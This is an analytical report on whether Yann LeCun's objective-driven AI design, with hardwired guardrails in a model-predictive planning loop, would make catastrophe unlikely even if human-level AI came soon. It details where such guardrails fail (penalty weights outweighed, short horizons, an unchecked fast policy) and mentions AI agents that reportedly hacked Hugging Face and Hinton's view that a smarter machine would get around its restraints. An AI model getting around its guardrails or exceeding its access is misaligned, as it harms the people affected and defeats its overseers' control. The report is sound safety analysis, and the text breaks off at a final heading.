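# Would AI that is controllable by design justify low concern about catastrophe, even if it arrived soon?

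## What is claimed, and by whom?

Objective-driven AI is a proposed kind of AI that would choose its actions by minimising an explicit objective at the moment of acting, within limits its builders fix in advance. The French computer scientist Yann LeCun coined the name and published the underlying design in 2022. He holds that such systems would be controllable and safe because of how they work. Many of his peers are much more worried about where AI is heading. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. According to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about the risks.

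The disagreement is about catastrophe, which here means an outcome in which AI kills a large share of humanity or permanently removes human control. It is often confused with a disagreement about timelines, which are estimates of when AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work will arrive. Someone who expects such AI to be a century away can be unworried about catastrophe without any view on how the AI will work. LeCun's claim about design, by contrast, concerns what such AI would be like whenever someone builds it.

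### LeCun and AMI Labs

LeCun began working on neural networks as a doctoral student in Paris in the 1980s. Neural networks are programs whose behaviour depends on many numbers adjusted by training. He continued at Bell Labs and AT&T in New Jersey. There, according to Liberty Science Center's *Yann LeCun*, he developed ways for machines to read handwriting and print, which banks adopted to scan cheques. He joined Meta, then called Facebook, in 2013. He spent five years there as founding director of FAIR, the company's fundamental research laboratory, and seven as chief AI scientist, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*.

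On 19 November 2025 LeCun announced that he would leave Meta at the end of the year. In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he says he left because Meta's AI organisation turned in 2025 to catching up on large language models, at the urging of people who believed that making those models bigger would lead to human-level AI. He had publicly rejected that belief for years. He is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, headquartered in Paris, and remains a professor at New York University. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that the company was seeking money at a valuation of about $3.5 billion before it launched.

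AMI Labs builds world models. In LeCun's usage, a world model is the part of an AI system that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and a proposed action. Given a car's speed, the bend ahead and a planned turn of the wheel, a good world model would predict whether the car will skid. The company is aiming at industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare. Its *Real World. Real Intelligence* promises systems that "are controllable and safe" and that plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails".

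LeCun has a commercial interest in the claim because he chairs a company that sells controllability. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he advises ignoring the chief executives of AI companies because they have a vested interest in talking up their products. His own claim ought to be treated with some scepticism for the same reason, but not much, because he was making the argument more than two years before he announced the company, while he worked for a firm that was building the models he criticised.

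### Why LeCun distrusts fine-tuning

The claim makes most sense as a criticism of the dominant technology, large language models. A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). It answers a question by predicting one token, adding it to the text so far, and repeating until the answer is complete. This training teaches the model what text looks like, but not which of the many plausible continuations its makers would want.

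Developers deal with that in a further stage called fine-tuning. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, describe two common methods. In one, experts write good answers and developers train the model on them. In the other, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces many answers, people rate them, and the training adjusts the network's numbers so that answers like the preferred ones become more likely. A model trained this way will usually decline to explain how to make a poison, but no line of the program forbids it from doing so. The refusal is a tendency that the examples happened to produce, and it is spread across billions of numbers.

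LeCun's main objection to fine-tuning is that people can ask an unlimited number of questions and developers can train for only some of them, so there is always what he calls a "long tail" of prompts that the training did not cover. In the conversation with Manyika, he uses this to explain why a model that seemed brilliant can suddenly produce nonsense. The same reasoning applies to harm. A model may have learned to refuse a request in every wording its trainers thought of, and still comply with a wording they missed. This seems right as an argument that fine-tuning gives no guarantee, since good behaviour on a finite set of examples does not logically imply good behaviour elsewhere.

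He has also offered a mathematical argument, and it is much weaker. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

which shrinks towards zero as the answer grows. With e at one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens comes out correct about 37% of the time, and one of 5,000 tokens less than 1% of the time. LeCun (2023), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of slides for a lecture at MIT, concluded from this that language models "are not controllable" and that nothing short of a major redesign would fix them. The formula assumes, however, that errors strike independently at a constant rate and that no later token can repair an earlier mistake. A model that notices a slip and corrects it breaks the last assumption. LeCun's own recent remarks sit awkwardly with the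 argument too. The 2023 slides put reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things language models are not good for. By October 2026, at a press event in Seoul, he was exempting mathematics and software development from his verdict that current AI merely replays what humanity already knows, as the Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, recorded. Both fields depend on long chains of steps in which one uncorrected error can spoil the result.

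LeCun wants to replace fine-tuning with a system that checks the predicted consequences of an action against fixed criteria before it acts. The criteria would be part of the machine and would apply to situations nobody had trained it on. He uses the phrase safety "by design" to contrast this approach with fine-tuning.

### The claim from 2022 to 2026

The idea did not start out mainly as a safety proposal. Meta AI's first outline of it, *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (February 2022), described a module that computes the system's "discomfort". It said that one part of this module, the intrinsic cost, would be "hard-wired and immutable (not trainable)". Damage to the machine would raise the intrinsic cost, and so would violating "hard-coded behavioral constraints".

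The full position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), followed in June. It mostly treats the intrinsic cost as the machine's equivalent of animal drives. A robot might register something like pain when a force overloads its joints and something like hunger when its battery runs low. Designers might add curiosity, so that the robot explores, or a good feeling when nearby humans show joy, so that it acquires a kind of empathy. The abstract does not mention safety, but the paper contains the beginnings of the later claim. LeCun wrote that the intrinsic cost must be closed to both learning and outside modification to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

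A year later, the safety claim was more prominent. The MIT slides of 21 July 2023 describe a task objective, which measures how far a predicted outcome is from the goal, and a separate guardrail objective, defined as "Immutable objective terms that ensure safety". According to the slides, chatbots built on this plan would not need RLHF, and minimising the costs "gives guarantees".

LeCun makes weaker claims elsewhere in the same slides. On the summary page, he writes that the guardrails "can make" systems safe, not that they ensure it. His answer to the alignment problem (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want) is trial and error, with testing in sandboxed systems, which are sealed off from the outside world. He compares the work to making laws, which he describes as designing objectives for human and superhuman entities. An architecture that guarantees safety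 would do so from the first day of use. But if engineers have to discover the right guardrails by trying them out, safety comes from what they learn, and the architecture gives them a good place to put it. LeCun seems never to have clearly chosen between these two positions.

The phrase that stuck, "by design", appeared in LeCun's lectures over the next two years. It means that a system is safe because of how its makers built it, not because training happened to produce good behaviour. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), prepared for a talk at Harvard in March 2024, lists what advanced machine intelligence would require: world models learned from sensory input, persistent memory, the ability to plan, and systems that are "controllable & safe", with the gloss "By design, not by fine-tuning". In Paris in February 2025, he said that safety by fine-tuning is "the case for LLMs" (large language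 models), according to the transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. In another talk, summarised in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he predicted that built-in guardrails will make future systems safe by construction.

LeCun had said little about what the guardrails would contain until August 2025, when he replied to a proposal by Hinton. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, Hinton had suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts, because he considered a mother controlled by her baby the one good example of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. LeCun answered on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of his own long-standing proposal. midian182's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quotes his post, in which he proposed to "hardwire the architecture" so that a system could only pursue goals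 people set for it, within guardrails. He named submission to humans and empathy as the two essential guardrails, but also wanted many simpler ones. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* repeats his examples of not running people over and not swinging an arm about when people are near, particularly while holding a kitchen knife.

LeCun presented this as agreement, and both men do think builders should install something like instincts, but they disagree about whether submission can be one of them. Hinton argued at the conference that keeping a much smarter machine subservient will not work, because it will find ways around whatever restrains it. He wanted machines that care about people *instead of* machines that obey them, whereas LeCun put obedience first on his list.

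In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, and other incidents followed. In an interview that Fortune published on 1 October, LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about these incidents and was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blamed the incidents on bad containment and poor oversight. His lack of concern about them can't come from confidence in controllable design, because the agents ran on language models, which he had been calling uncontrollable since at least 2023.

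### Three reasons for low concern

LeCun gives three separate reasons for low concern, and he tends to give them together. All three appear on the closing pages of the MIT slides. They are that human-level AI is "years to decades" away, with many problems to solve first; that objective-driven systems "will be made subservient to humans"; and that there are risks, "as with every technology", but people can mitigate all of them. He gave a similar mix of reasons at the Seoul event three years later. 박 reports him saying that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity, that developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft once proper safety standards are in place, and that progress comes gradually across many fields, so no all-powerful system will appear overnight.

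The reason for low concern that most people associate with Yann LeCun is that very capable AI is still far off. He told Axios that AI researchers have a long history of excessive optimism about when machines will overtake people. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that current systems "fool us into thinking they are smart" through their command of language. If he is right, there is not much to fear for now. But this reason would no longer apply if very capable AI arrived in three years, whatever the merits of his architecture.

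LeCun's confidence that society will cope rests on separate facts about regulators, safety standards, competition between developers, and the time available to correct mistakes. It must also account for misuse, since a hardwired guardrail constrains a machine only if the builder chooses to install it. Asked in 2023 what happens when bad people obtain powerful AI, he replied that their systems would be inferior to "the Good Guys' AI police". That is a forecast about who will have the better technology, and it could be true or false whether or not anyone can design a controllable machine.

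Airliners are safe partly because of their engineering and partly because of a century of crashes, investigations and rules, and LeCun's comparison with aircraft draws on both. The two are easy to confuse, so a listener may think he has argued for safe design when much of his argument depends on institutions and experience.

Other researchers have little concern about catastrophe but do not mention design. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works at the French research institute Inria, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term, and he prefers to study AI as an economic and social phenomenon. His view does not depend on whether guardrails can work.

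This report tests one of the three reasons, controllable design. LeCun has developed it further as engineering than the other two, and it is the only one that includes a promise about the machine itself. The report discusses the other two where the case for controllable design depends on them. In Seoul, LeCun said that developers can also fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, but in 2023 he had written that such models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." Perhaps he meant only that fine-tuning is good enough for systems as limited as he thinks today's are. If so, the case for safety by design is about stronger future systems, whose strength would also make a failure of the guardrails catastrophic.

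## What would make a low risk estimate independent of timelines?

An estimate of the risk from AI combines two judgements. One is about when very capable AI will arrive, if it ever does, and the other is about how likely catastrophe would be once it had. Write p(t) for the probability that AI matching or exceeding people at most intellectual work first arrives in year t. Write r(t) for the conditional risk, which is the probability of catastrophe given that it arrives in that year. The overall risk R is then a sum over all the years in the period someone cares about:

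R = Σₜ p(t) × r(t)

LeCun is talking about p(t) when he says how far off human-level AI is, and about r(t) when he claims that guardrails will make AI safe by construction. A low value of either makes R small, so someone who hears only R cannot tell which of the two judgements made it small.

Two people, Anna and Ben, could both put the risk of catastrophe this century near 3%. Anna doubts that very capable AI will arrive in that time, but thinks it would be extremely dangerous if it did. Ben is nearly sure it will arrive and thinks it would probably be fine.

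| | Probability of arrival | Conditional risk | Overall risk | Overall risk once arrival is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3% | 30% |
| Ben | 0.9 | 0.03 | 2.7% | 3% |

Anna and Ben would give similar answers in an opinion poll, since both think the risk of catastrophe is low. Suppose they then learn that AI is certain to arrive within a few years. Anna's estimate rises tenfold, while Ben's barely changes. Ben has a timeline-independent ground for his low estimate, which is a reason to expect low conditional risk whatever the arrival date.

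The example is too favorable to Ben in one respect, because it assumes his conditional risk is the same for every arrival date. His 3% might be his estimate for arrival in 2070, after decades of safety work. In that case, the news should worry him too.

### Strong and weak independence

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) considered how the risk from a superintelligence (an AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field) depends on when it is created. He guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that the chance might have been 90% or higher without any safety research. In his estimate, each further year of research would lower the risk by about one percentage point, so it would approach zero after roughly 50 years.

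The straight line is a simplification, and McAleese called his numbers very uncertain. Progress might slow as researchers run out of easier problems, or speed up as more people join the field and it becomes clearer which techniques the first superintelligence will use.

On his line, someone who is sure that superintelligence will arrive in 2062 should put the risk at 10%, rising to 40% if they become sure it will arrive in 2032. Arrival is certain in both cases, so the whole increase comes from losing thirty years of preparation. Timelines can therefore affect a risk estimate through both the chance that AI arrives within the period and the amount of preparation people have done before it arrives.

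A design could make risk independent of timelines in a strong or a weak sense. In the strong sense, r(t) is low and roughly flat, so arrival in 2028 would be about as safe as arrival in 2060. In the weak sense, the design makes r(t) lower than it would otherwise have been at each date, but r(t) still depends on preparation. If controllable design halved every figure on McAleese's line, for example, the risk from arrival in 2062 would fall from 10% to 5%, and the risk from arrival in 2028 from 44% to 22%. Such a design would be well worth having, but a 22% chance of catastrophe would still be cause for concern. Low concern about early arrival therefore requires the strong form, or a weak form in which the risk is very small even at early dates.

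Most experts seem to think that catastrophe is more likely if AI progresses faster. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and skilled forecasters to estimate the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The median expert put it at 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

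Some of that gap could come from p(t), since in a slow world such AI might not arrive by 2100. But if the conditional risk were 10% in both worlds, the chance of arrival by 2100 in the slow world would have to be only 20% for the overall risk to be 2%. The same panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist before 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey defined AGI as an affordable system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk occupation. If the chance of arrival is 80%, an overall risk of 2% implies a conditional risk of about 2.5%, a quarter of the figure for rapid progress.

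This calculation is rough because the two surveys used different definitions. LeCun could also object that the panellists may not have had objective-driven AI in mind. He would then need to explain why the pattern that both optimists and pessimists expect would not apply to such systems.

### Do timelines explain why people disagree?

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, found that people's disagreement about catastrophe was not mainly a disagreement about whether to expect powerful AI. In 2023, eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing with one another. At the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the median sceptic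 gave 0.12%.

Both groups nevertheless thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The worried gave this a probability of 88% and the sceptics 90%. Dividing each group's risk by its probability of arrival gives a conditional risk of about 23% for the worried and 0.13% for the sceptics. On these figures, the whole disagreement is about r, and the sceptics resemble Ben.

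In their other answers, the sceptics seem more like Anna. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the next thousand years, on a broader set of bad outcomes that included very low well-being and large falls in population. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. The sceptics' tiny figure for 2100 thus seems to depend partly on timelines after all, specifically on when AI will become the main force that determines the future, which they expect to happen centuries after AI outperforms people at most work.

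Events in the next few years may not settle much of the participants' disagreement. The answer to one of the best questions they found that would be resolved by 2030 was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

People also tend to hold several reasons for low concern at once. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and professionals. 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, 37% that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Agreement that AGI is too far away correlated strongly with other beliefs in the survey. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed responded. Field also asked when respondents *wanted* AGI, not when they expected it, so the survey cannot show how much their concern depends on the arrival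 date. The results do suggest that LeCun is not unusual in combining a claim about distance with a claim about control.

### Which reason supports LeCun's low estimate?

Field reports LeCun's probability of catastrophe as effectively zero, which fits his remark to Forlini in 2026 that he was not worried "at all". His timelines have varied more. In March 2024, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that getting all the necessary parts to work together would take "at least a decade and probably much more" (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). At Davos in January 2025, he said he expected a new paradigm for AI architectures within three to five years, or between 2028 and 2030 (World Economic Forum, *Debating Technology*).

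That July LeCun said that systems matching or surpassing human intelligence in nearly all domains might arrive within the next decade. According to the transcript, five years was the shortest time he could imagine for "being on a good path" to human-level intelligence. He added that it could be ten years and would probably be more, because the work is almost always harder than people think. The Digital Watch summary reports this less cautiously, as a forecast of five to ten years. By January 2026, according to an online summary of an interview in Davos, he was predicting human-level AI within ten years but rejecting predictions of "next year".

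These timelines are not especially long. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected AGI in 2050 if it comes this century, with only a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039. LeCun's timelines seem long mainly in comparison with those of colleagues who expect AGI almost immediately.

His forecasts also limit how much a distant arrival date can support his low estimate of the risk. He told Manyika he has "no question" that machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in all domains. If arrival is practically certain, the values of p(t) add up to almost one, and R becomes an average of r(t) over the dates he thinks likely. That average can be close to zero only if r(t) is close to zero at most of those dates. A later arrival only postpones the danger, so LeCun must have some other reason for thinking that human-level AI will be safe when it arrives in the 2030s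 or later.

The same reasoning doesn't show how risky he thinks arrival in 2028 would be, because he gives that date almost no probability. His r(2028) could be 1% or 40% without affecting his overall estimate, and he seems never to have said which it is. His forecasts became somewhat shorter between 2024 and 2026, but his concern didn't visibly increase. This is weak evidence that a distant arrival date isn't his main reason for low concern, because the ranges he gave overlap and all of them leave several years to prepare.

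LeCun gave his other reasons in one answer in July 2025, when Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic asked why he was confident that AI would not act against its creators. According to the transcript on Digital Watch, he first said that human-level AI will not arrive as a single event and that developers will build something like a rat or a cat first, so "we're going to have some time" to work out how to make the systems safe. He then made his usual case for built-in guardrails. He conceded that how to design or train a system's objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem", though he thought it was feasible to solve.

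This answer makes the low risk estimate only weakly independent of timelines, because engineers need the extra years to find out what the guardrails should be. He had been more explicit on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, where he said there would be no silver bullet and no mathematical proof of safety. He said systems would sometimes do unexpected things because a guardrail was wrong, and engineers would then correct it. He called it "ridiculous" to think that getting a guardrail slightly wrong would kill everyone.

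Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break that podcast conversation into premises. They compared LeCun's with those of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who holds that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. They traced the disagreement to three questions:

- Will capability arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace?
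- Could a population of good AIs make a catastrophic failure recoverable?
- Does the historical pattern of countermeasures following new threats apply to dangers that allow no second chance?

Four other disagreements followed from the question of whether AI would arrive gradually. The quality of LeCun's guardrails was not one of the root disagreements. But Koçak and colleagues studied only what guests said on one podcast, and in their wider comparison of optimists and pessimists, the central issue was whether makers can anticipate and control what they design.

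AI could arrive gradually and still arrive soon. Developers could progress from cat-level to human-level AI in thirty years or in two, and either would be gradual in the sense that no machine suddenly becomes superintelligent. LeCun's argument depends on the slower version, because people must have time at each stage to notice and fix mistakes. If his forecasts are right, the new architecture will appear between 2028 and 2030, and human-level AI could follow by about 2036. That would leave engineers roughly six to eight years to learn about guardrails from working examples of it. Earlier research might help, but McAleese points out that safety experiments on the wrong architecture may be less relevant.

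LeCun probably believes that r(t) is low for the arrival dates he expects, partly because of the design and partly because of the time he expects people to have. It is unclear how low he would put it without that time.

### Two meanings of "if it arrived soon"

Human-level AI could arrive early because objective-driven AI succeeds faster than LeCun expects. For example, someone might get the architecture working in 2027, and it might reach human level a year later. The risk would then depend on whether guardrails can be good enough after very little testing.

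In the other version, very capable AI arrives soon and may have any design. It could well be an extension of today's language models. Such a system would not contain LeCun's guardrails, so they would not protect anyone from it.

LeCun would probably reply that the second version cannot happen, because language models lack what human-level AI needs. In the Digital Watch transcript, Thompson asked whether they would never get there, and LeCun answered that something will, but that by then "we will not be able to call them LLMs anymore". If only objective-driven systems can reach human-level AI, both versions describe the same event.

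But the sooner very capable AI arrives, the less likely it is to have the design that is supposed to make it safe. If human-level AI appeared next year, before the paradigm he is waiting for, the obvious explanation would be that developers had built it on language models.

Suppose for illustration that the conditional risk is 1% for objective-driven systems and 30% for all others. With a 90% chance that the first very capable systems are objective-driven, the overall conditional risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30%, or 3.9%. If that chance drops to 20%, the risk rises to about 24%, even though the design is just as safe.

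One of LeCun's arguments would apply to AI of any design. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. Social species such as baboons and chimpanzees have that desire hardwired, he said, while orangutans, which are almost as smart as people, do not. If machines have no such desire unless someone builds it in, language models should be less dangerous too. But this argument is about machines' motives, so whether it is right does not depend on whether guardrails work.

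### The premises the argument needs

For controllable design to justify low concern about early arrival of any kind, five things have to be true:

1. People can write guardrails that rule out catastrophe, in a form that a machine can compute.
2. The guardrails still work when the system plans, which means searching for the best sequence of actions with a learned and imperfect model of the world.
3. A system more capable than its makers keeps its guardrails, and neither removes them nor finds a way around them.
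4. The developers who first build very capable AI use this design.
5. People have enough time to find and correct mistakes before one of them becomes catastrophic.

A low risk estimate would be strongly independent of timelines only if the machine's design made it safe. If engineers could write adequate guardrails on the first attempt, and those guardrails stayed in place and held when the system planned, an objective-driven system would be safe in 2028 for the same reasons as in 2060, since nobody would need extra years to correct mistakes. The more engineers rely on trial and error, the more safety depends on how much time they have, and LeCun expects a good deal of trial and error. Whether developers adopt the design is a separate question, which could be decisive unless we assume that any AI that arrives soon is objective-driven.

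## How would such a system plan, and where do its guardrails act?

An objective-driven system would repeat the same calculation every time it acts, and its guardrails would be part of that calculation. LeCun set out the steps in his 2022 paper, and he has used a robot with a kitchen knife to explain what guardrails are for. Suppose such a robot is at the sink, holding a knife. Its user wants the knife on a chopping board across the room, and someone is standing in between.

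### One planning cycle

The cycle begins when a trained neural network called an encoder turns the images from the robot's cameras into a representation. This representation, written s₀, is a long list of numbers that stands for the current state of the kitchen.

The planner, which LeCun calls the actor, proposes a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. These might be small movements of the wheels and arm over the next few seconds.

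The world model then predicts where those actions would lead. From s₀ and a₀ it computes the next state, s₁. From s₁ and a₁ it computes s₂, and it continues in this way to the end of the sequence:

sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ)

The world model predicts these states before the robot moves. They are also lists of numbers, not pictures, because LeCun wants the model to be a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA predicts abstract representations of data instead of pixels or words, so it can leave out details that are irrelevant or impossible to predict, such as the pattern of ripples in the sink.

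The cost module scores each predicted state, with higher scores for worse states, and adds up the scores. The planner changes the actions to lower the total, and the world model and cost module evaluate the new sequence. This can repeat many times. If the cost changes smoothly as the actions change, the planner can calculate which way to adjust each action. If the cost jumps abruptly, LeCun suggests other kinds of search, including the tree search used in game-playing programs.

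When the planner has found a sequence with a low cost, the robot carries out only the first action or the first few. It then looks at the kitchen again and starts a new cycle. If the person has stepped aside, the next plan reflects that. The system also stores the states and their costs in memory as training data.

Engineers call this procedure model-predictive control. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), a set of slides for a lecture at Brown University, traces the idea to the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure of 1962. In the classical version, engineers write the equations that govern the machine and choose the cost function, whereas in LeCun's version, the system learns the world model and part of the cost function from data. The long record of model-predictive control in industry is therefore good evidence that the planning loop works, but much weaker evidence that it works with a model learned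 from video.

Robots have already used the cycle for simple jobs. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), the planner receives a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted result has a representation close to the picture's. It draws random action sequences, scores them with the world model, and draws more sequences similar to the best ones. The robot performs the first action and plans again. According to the abstract, robot arms in two laboratories picked up and placed objects this way. The model had trained on less than 62 hours of robot video, and the researchers collected no data from the robots in those laboratories.

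That planner minimises only the distance to the goal, so it has no guardrail term. The planner in *UniJEPA* (2026), which adds up the squared distances between the goal and each predicted state, doesn't have one either. Such planners are at an early stage even without guardrails to satisfy. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes the performance of earlier ones as "promising yet still limited".

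### Penalties and hard constraints

In his lectures since 2023, LeCun has divided the cost into a task objective and a guardrail objective. The planner looks for the actions that give the smallest total F over the T states it predicts:

F = Σₜ [ task(sₜ) + w × guard(sₜ) ], for t = 1 to T

Here task(sₜ) is the task cost of a state, guard(sₜ) is its guardrail cost, and the weight w sets how much a violation counts. In slides for a January 2024 lecture, LeCun applied the task cost only to the final state but the guardrail costs to every state along the way, so the robot has to be safe throughout its trip to the chopping board.

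This formula makes the guardrail a penalty, but builders could make it a hard constraint instead. The planner would then minimise the task cost alone and reject any sequence in which guard(sₜ) exceeds zero at any step.

Suppose the planner is comparing three plans. In plan A, the system carries the knife straight past the person. In plan B, it waits for the person to move, and in plan C, it takes a long way round through the hall. Each cost in the table is a total over all the predicted states.

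| Plan | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total with w = 0.25 | Total with w = 1 | Under a hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pass the person | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | rejected |
| B: wait | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C: go round | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With a weight of 0.25, the robot carries the knife past the person, because passing has a total of 2 and waiting has a total of 3. With a weight of 1, it waits. The choice switches at 0.5, where the two totals are equal. Under a hard constraint, the planner rules out passing the person and chooses waiting over the detour because waiting has a lower total.

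A weight of 1 solves the problem only for these particular numbers. If the person settles in for a long phone call, the task cost of waiting might rise from 3 to 7. The detour still costs 6 and passing the person still costs 5, so the robot goes back to carrying the knife past them, even though the guardrail's weight and the danger from the knife haven't changed. A large enough gain on the task can outweigh a penalty, but not a hard constraint.

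Builders could make a penalty for violating a guardrail work as well as a constraint by giving it a large enough weight, if there is a limit to how much a plan can gain on the task and a minimum size for any violation. The weight then only has to exceed the largest gain divided by the smallest violation. If the largest gain is 100 and the smallest violation is 0.1, any weight above 1,000 is enough. But a system with open-ended goals may have no limit on its gains, and a guardrail that shades gradually from safe to unsafe has no smallest violation.

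LeCun's wording supports reading guardrails as either constraints or penalties. The Brown slides describe actions that accomplish a task "subject to safety guardrails", which is how mathematicians introduce a constraint, but diagrams in the same slides show "Guardrail Costs". The 2022 paper adds up weighted terms, which makes them penalties. His claim that guardrails can make a system safe by construction requires constraints, or weights so large that they act like constraints.

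Sometimes no plan can satisfy all the hard constraints, for instance if the person trips and falls towards the robot. Builders then need a fallback, and the obvious one, stopping immediately, may be the worst option if the robot is holding a knife.

Uncertainty is also a problem, since the same actions can lead to different futures. LeCun's 2024 slides allow planning for either the worst case or the average. Suppose a quicker plan has a task cost of 2, and in one predicted future out of 100 the person steps back into the blade, for a guardrail cost of 4. The average guardrail cost is 0.04, so with a weight of 1 the plan's total is 2.04, which is less than the cost of waiting. Worst-case planning would reject the plan, but only if the planner looked at that one future. With three possibilities at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 futures to check. The 2022 paper acknowledges this kind of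 growth and says the system would have to search selectively, so it could miss the harmful future.

### What the design guarantees

If the builders use hard constraints and the system acts only on plans it has checked, the design guarantees that every state the world model predicts for the chosen plan satisfies the guardrails as written. This guarantee follows from how the program works, so it holds even in situations that the system's training did not cover.

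The guarantee holds even if the search is poor, because a planner that overlooks good plans will only do the task badly or not at all. With penalties, a poor search is also a safety problem. A robot with a weight of 1 might never consider the better plan of waiting, and so carry the knife past the person.

The guarantee is about predictions, which can be wrong. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that how far a planner falls short of the best plan depends on the largest error in predicted cost among the plans it considers. *JEPA-Shield* (2026), which describes a safety layer for a JEPA planner, warns that a good predicted safety value does not by itself show that the real machine will respect the limit.

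Even perfect predictions cover only the states up to T, the planning horizon. If the robot predicts half a second ahead and its arm needs a full second to stop, every plan can look harmless until a collision is unavoidable. A longer horizon helps but takes more computation.

LeCun's answer is the critic, a trained component that predicts future values of the hardwired intrinsic cost. The system stores states in memory with the intrinsic cost of each. During training, the critic takes a stored state from time τ and adjusts itself to predict the intrinsic cost at a later time τ + δ. In the simplest version, it minimises the squared error

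( IC(s at time τ + δ) − TC(s at time τ) )²

where IC is the intrinsic cost and TC is the critic's prediction. After enough examples, the critic could learn that a fast-moving arm near a person tends to be followed by a high cost. The planner would then avoid that state even if the collision itself lay beyond the horizon. The memory can include imagined states as well as real ones, so the robot would not have to injure anyone to learn this. But the critic can be wrong about states unlike any in its memory. Safety beyond the horizon would therefore depend partly on training, which LeCun wanted to stop relying on.

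For dangers that take months to develop, LeCun proposes hierarchical planning, which works at several levels of detail. In his example of a trip from his New York University office to Paris, the top-level plan is to reach the airport and catch a flight. The level below covers how to get a taxi, and the lowest covers the movements needed to leave the building. Each predicted state at one level becomes a goal for the level below. LeCun's 2024 slides place guardrails at every level. A guardrail about knives belongs near the bottom, where the representation includes the blade's position. One against the permanent loss of human control would probably have to be near the top, where predictions reach furthest ahead but contain the least detail. In 2022, LeCun called hierarchical planning "a largely unsolved problem".

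### The fast policy

Planning is slow, and the system's single world model can work on only one task at a time, so the 2022 paper includes a shortcut. The system first plans the slow way and records the best action for each state, then trains a separate network, called a policy, to produce a similar action directly from the state. LeCun compares the two modes to psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast, automatic "System 1" and slow, deliberate "System 2" thinking. Several policies could run at once, much as a person can walk and talk without planning each step.

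When the policy acts on its own, it uses neither the world model nor the cost module, so nothing checks its actions against the guardrails. If the planner always kept the knife away from people, the policy will probably do the same in similar situations, but only because it learned from examples. LeCun criticises this kind of safety in language models. In the Brown slides, he complains that agents based on them go straight from state to action with "no way to imagine the effect of actions", a limitation that his own fast policy shares.

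The paper also describes a safer use of the policy, in which it suggests a starting point for the planner. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) works in a similar way. Trained networks propose candidate plans, and a fixed world model evaluates them and selects one. This is faster than refining every plan by repeated optimisation, and a builder could add a guardrail check to the selection. But it still takes some time, so a robot that must react within a few milliseconds might have to rely on the policy alone, and those could be the moments when a mistake does the most harm.

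### Why this is more than fine-tuning offers

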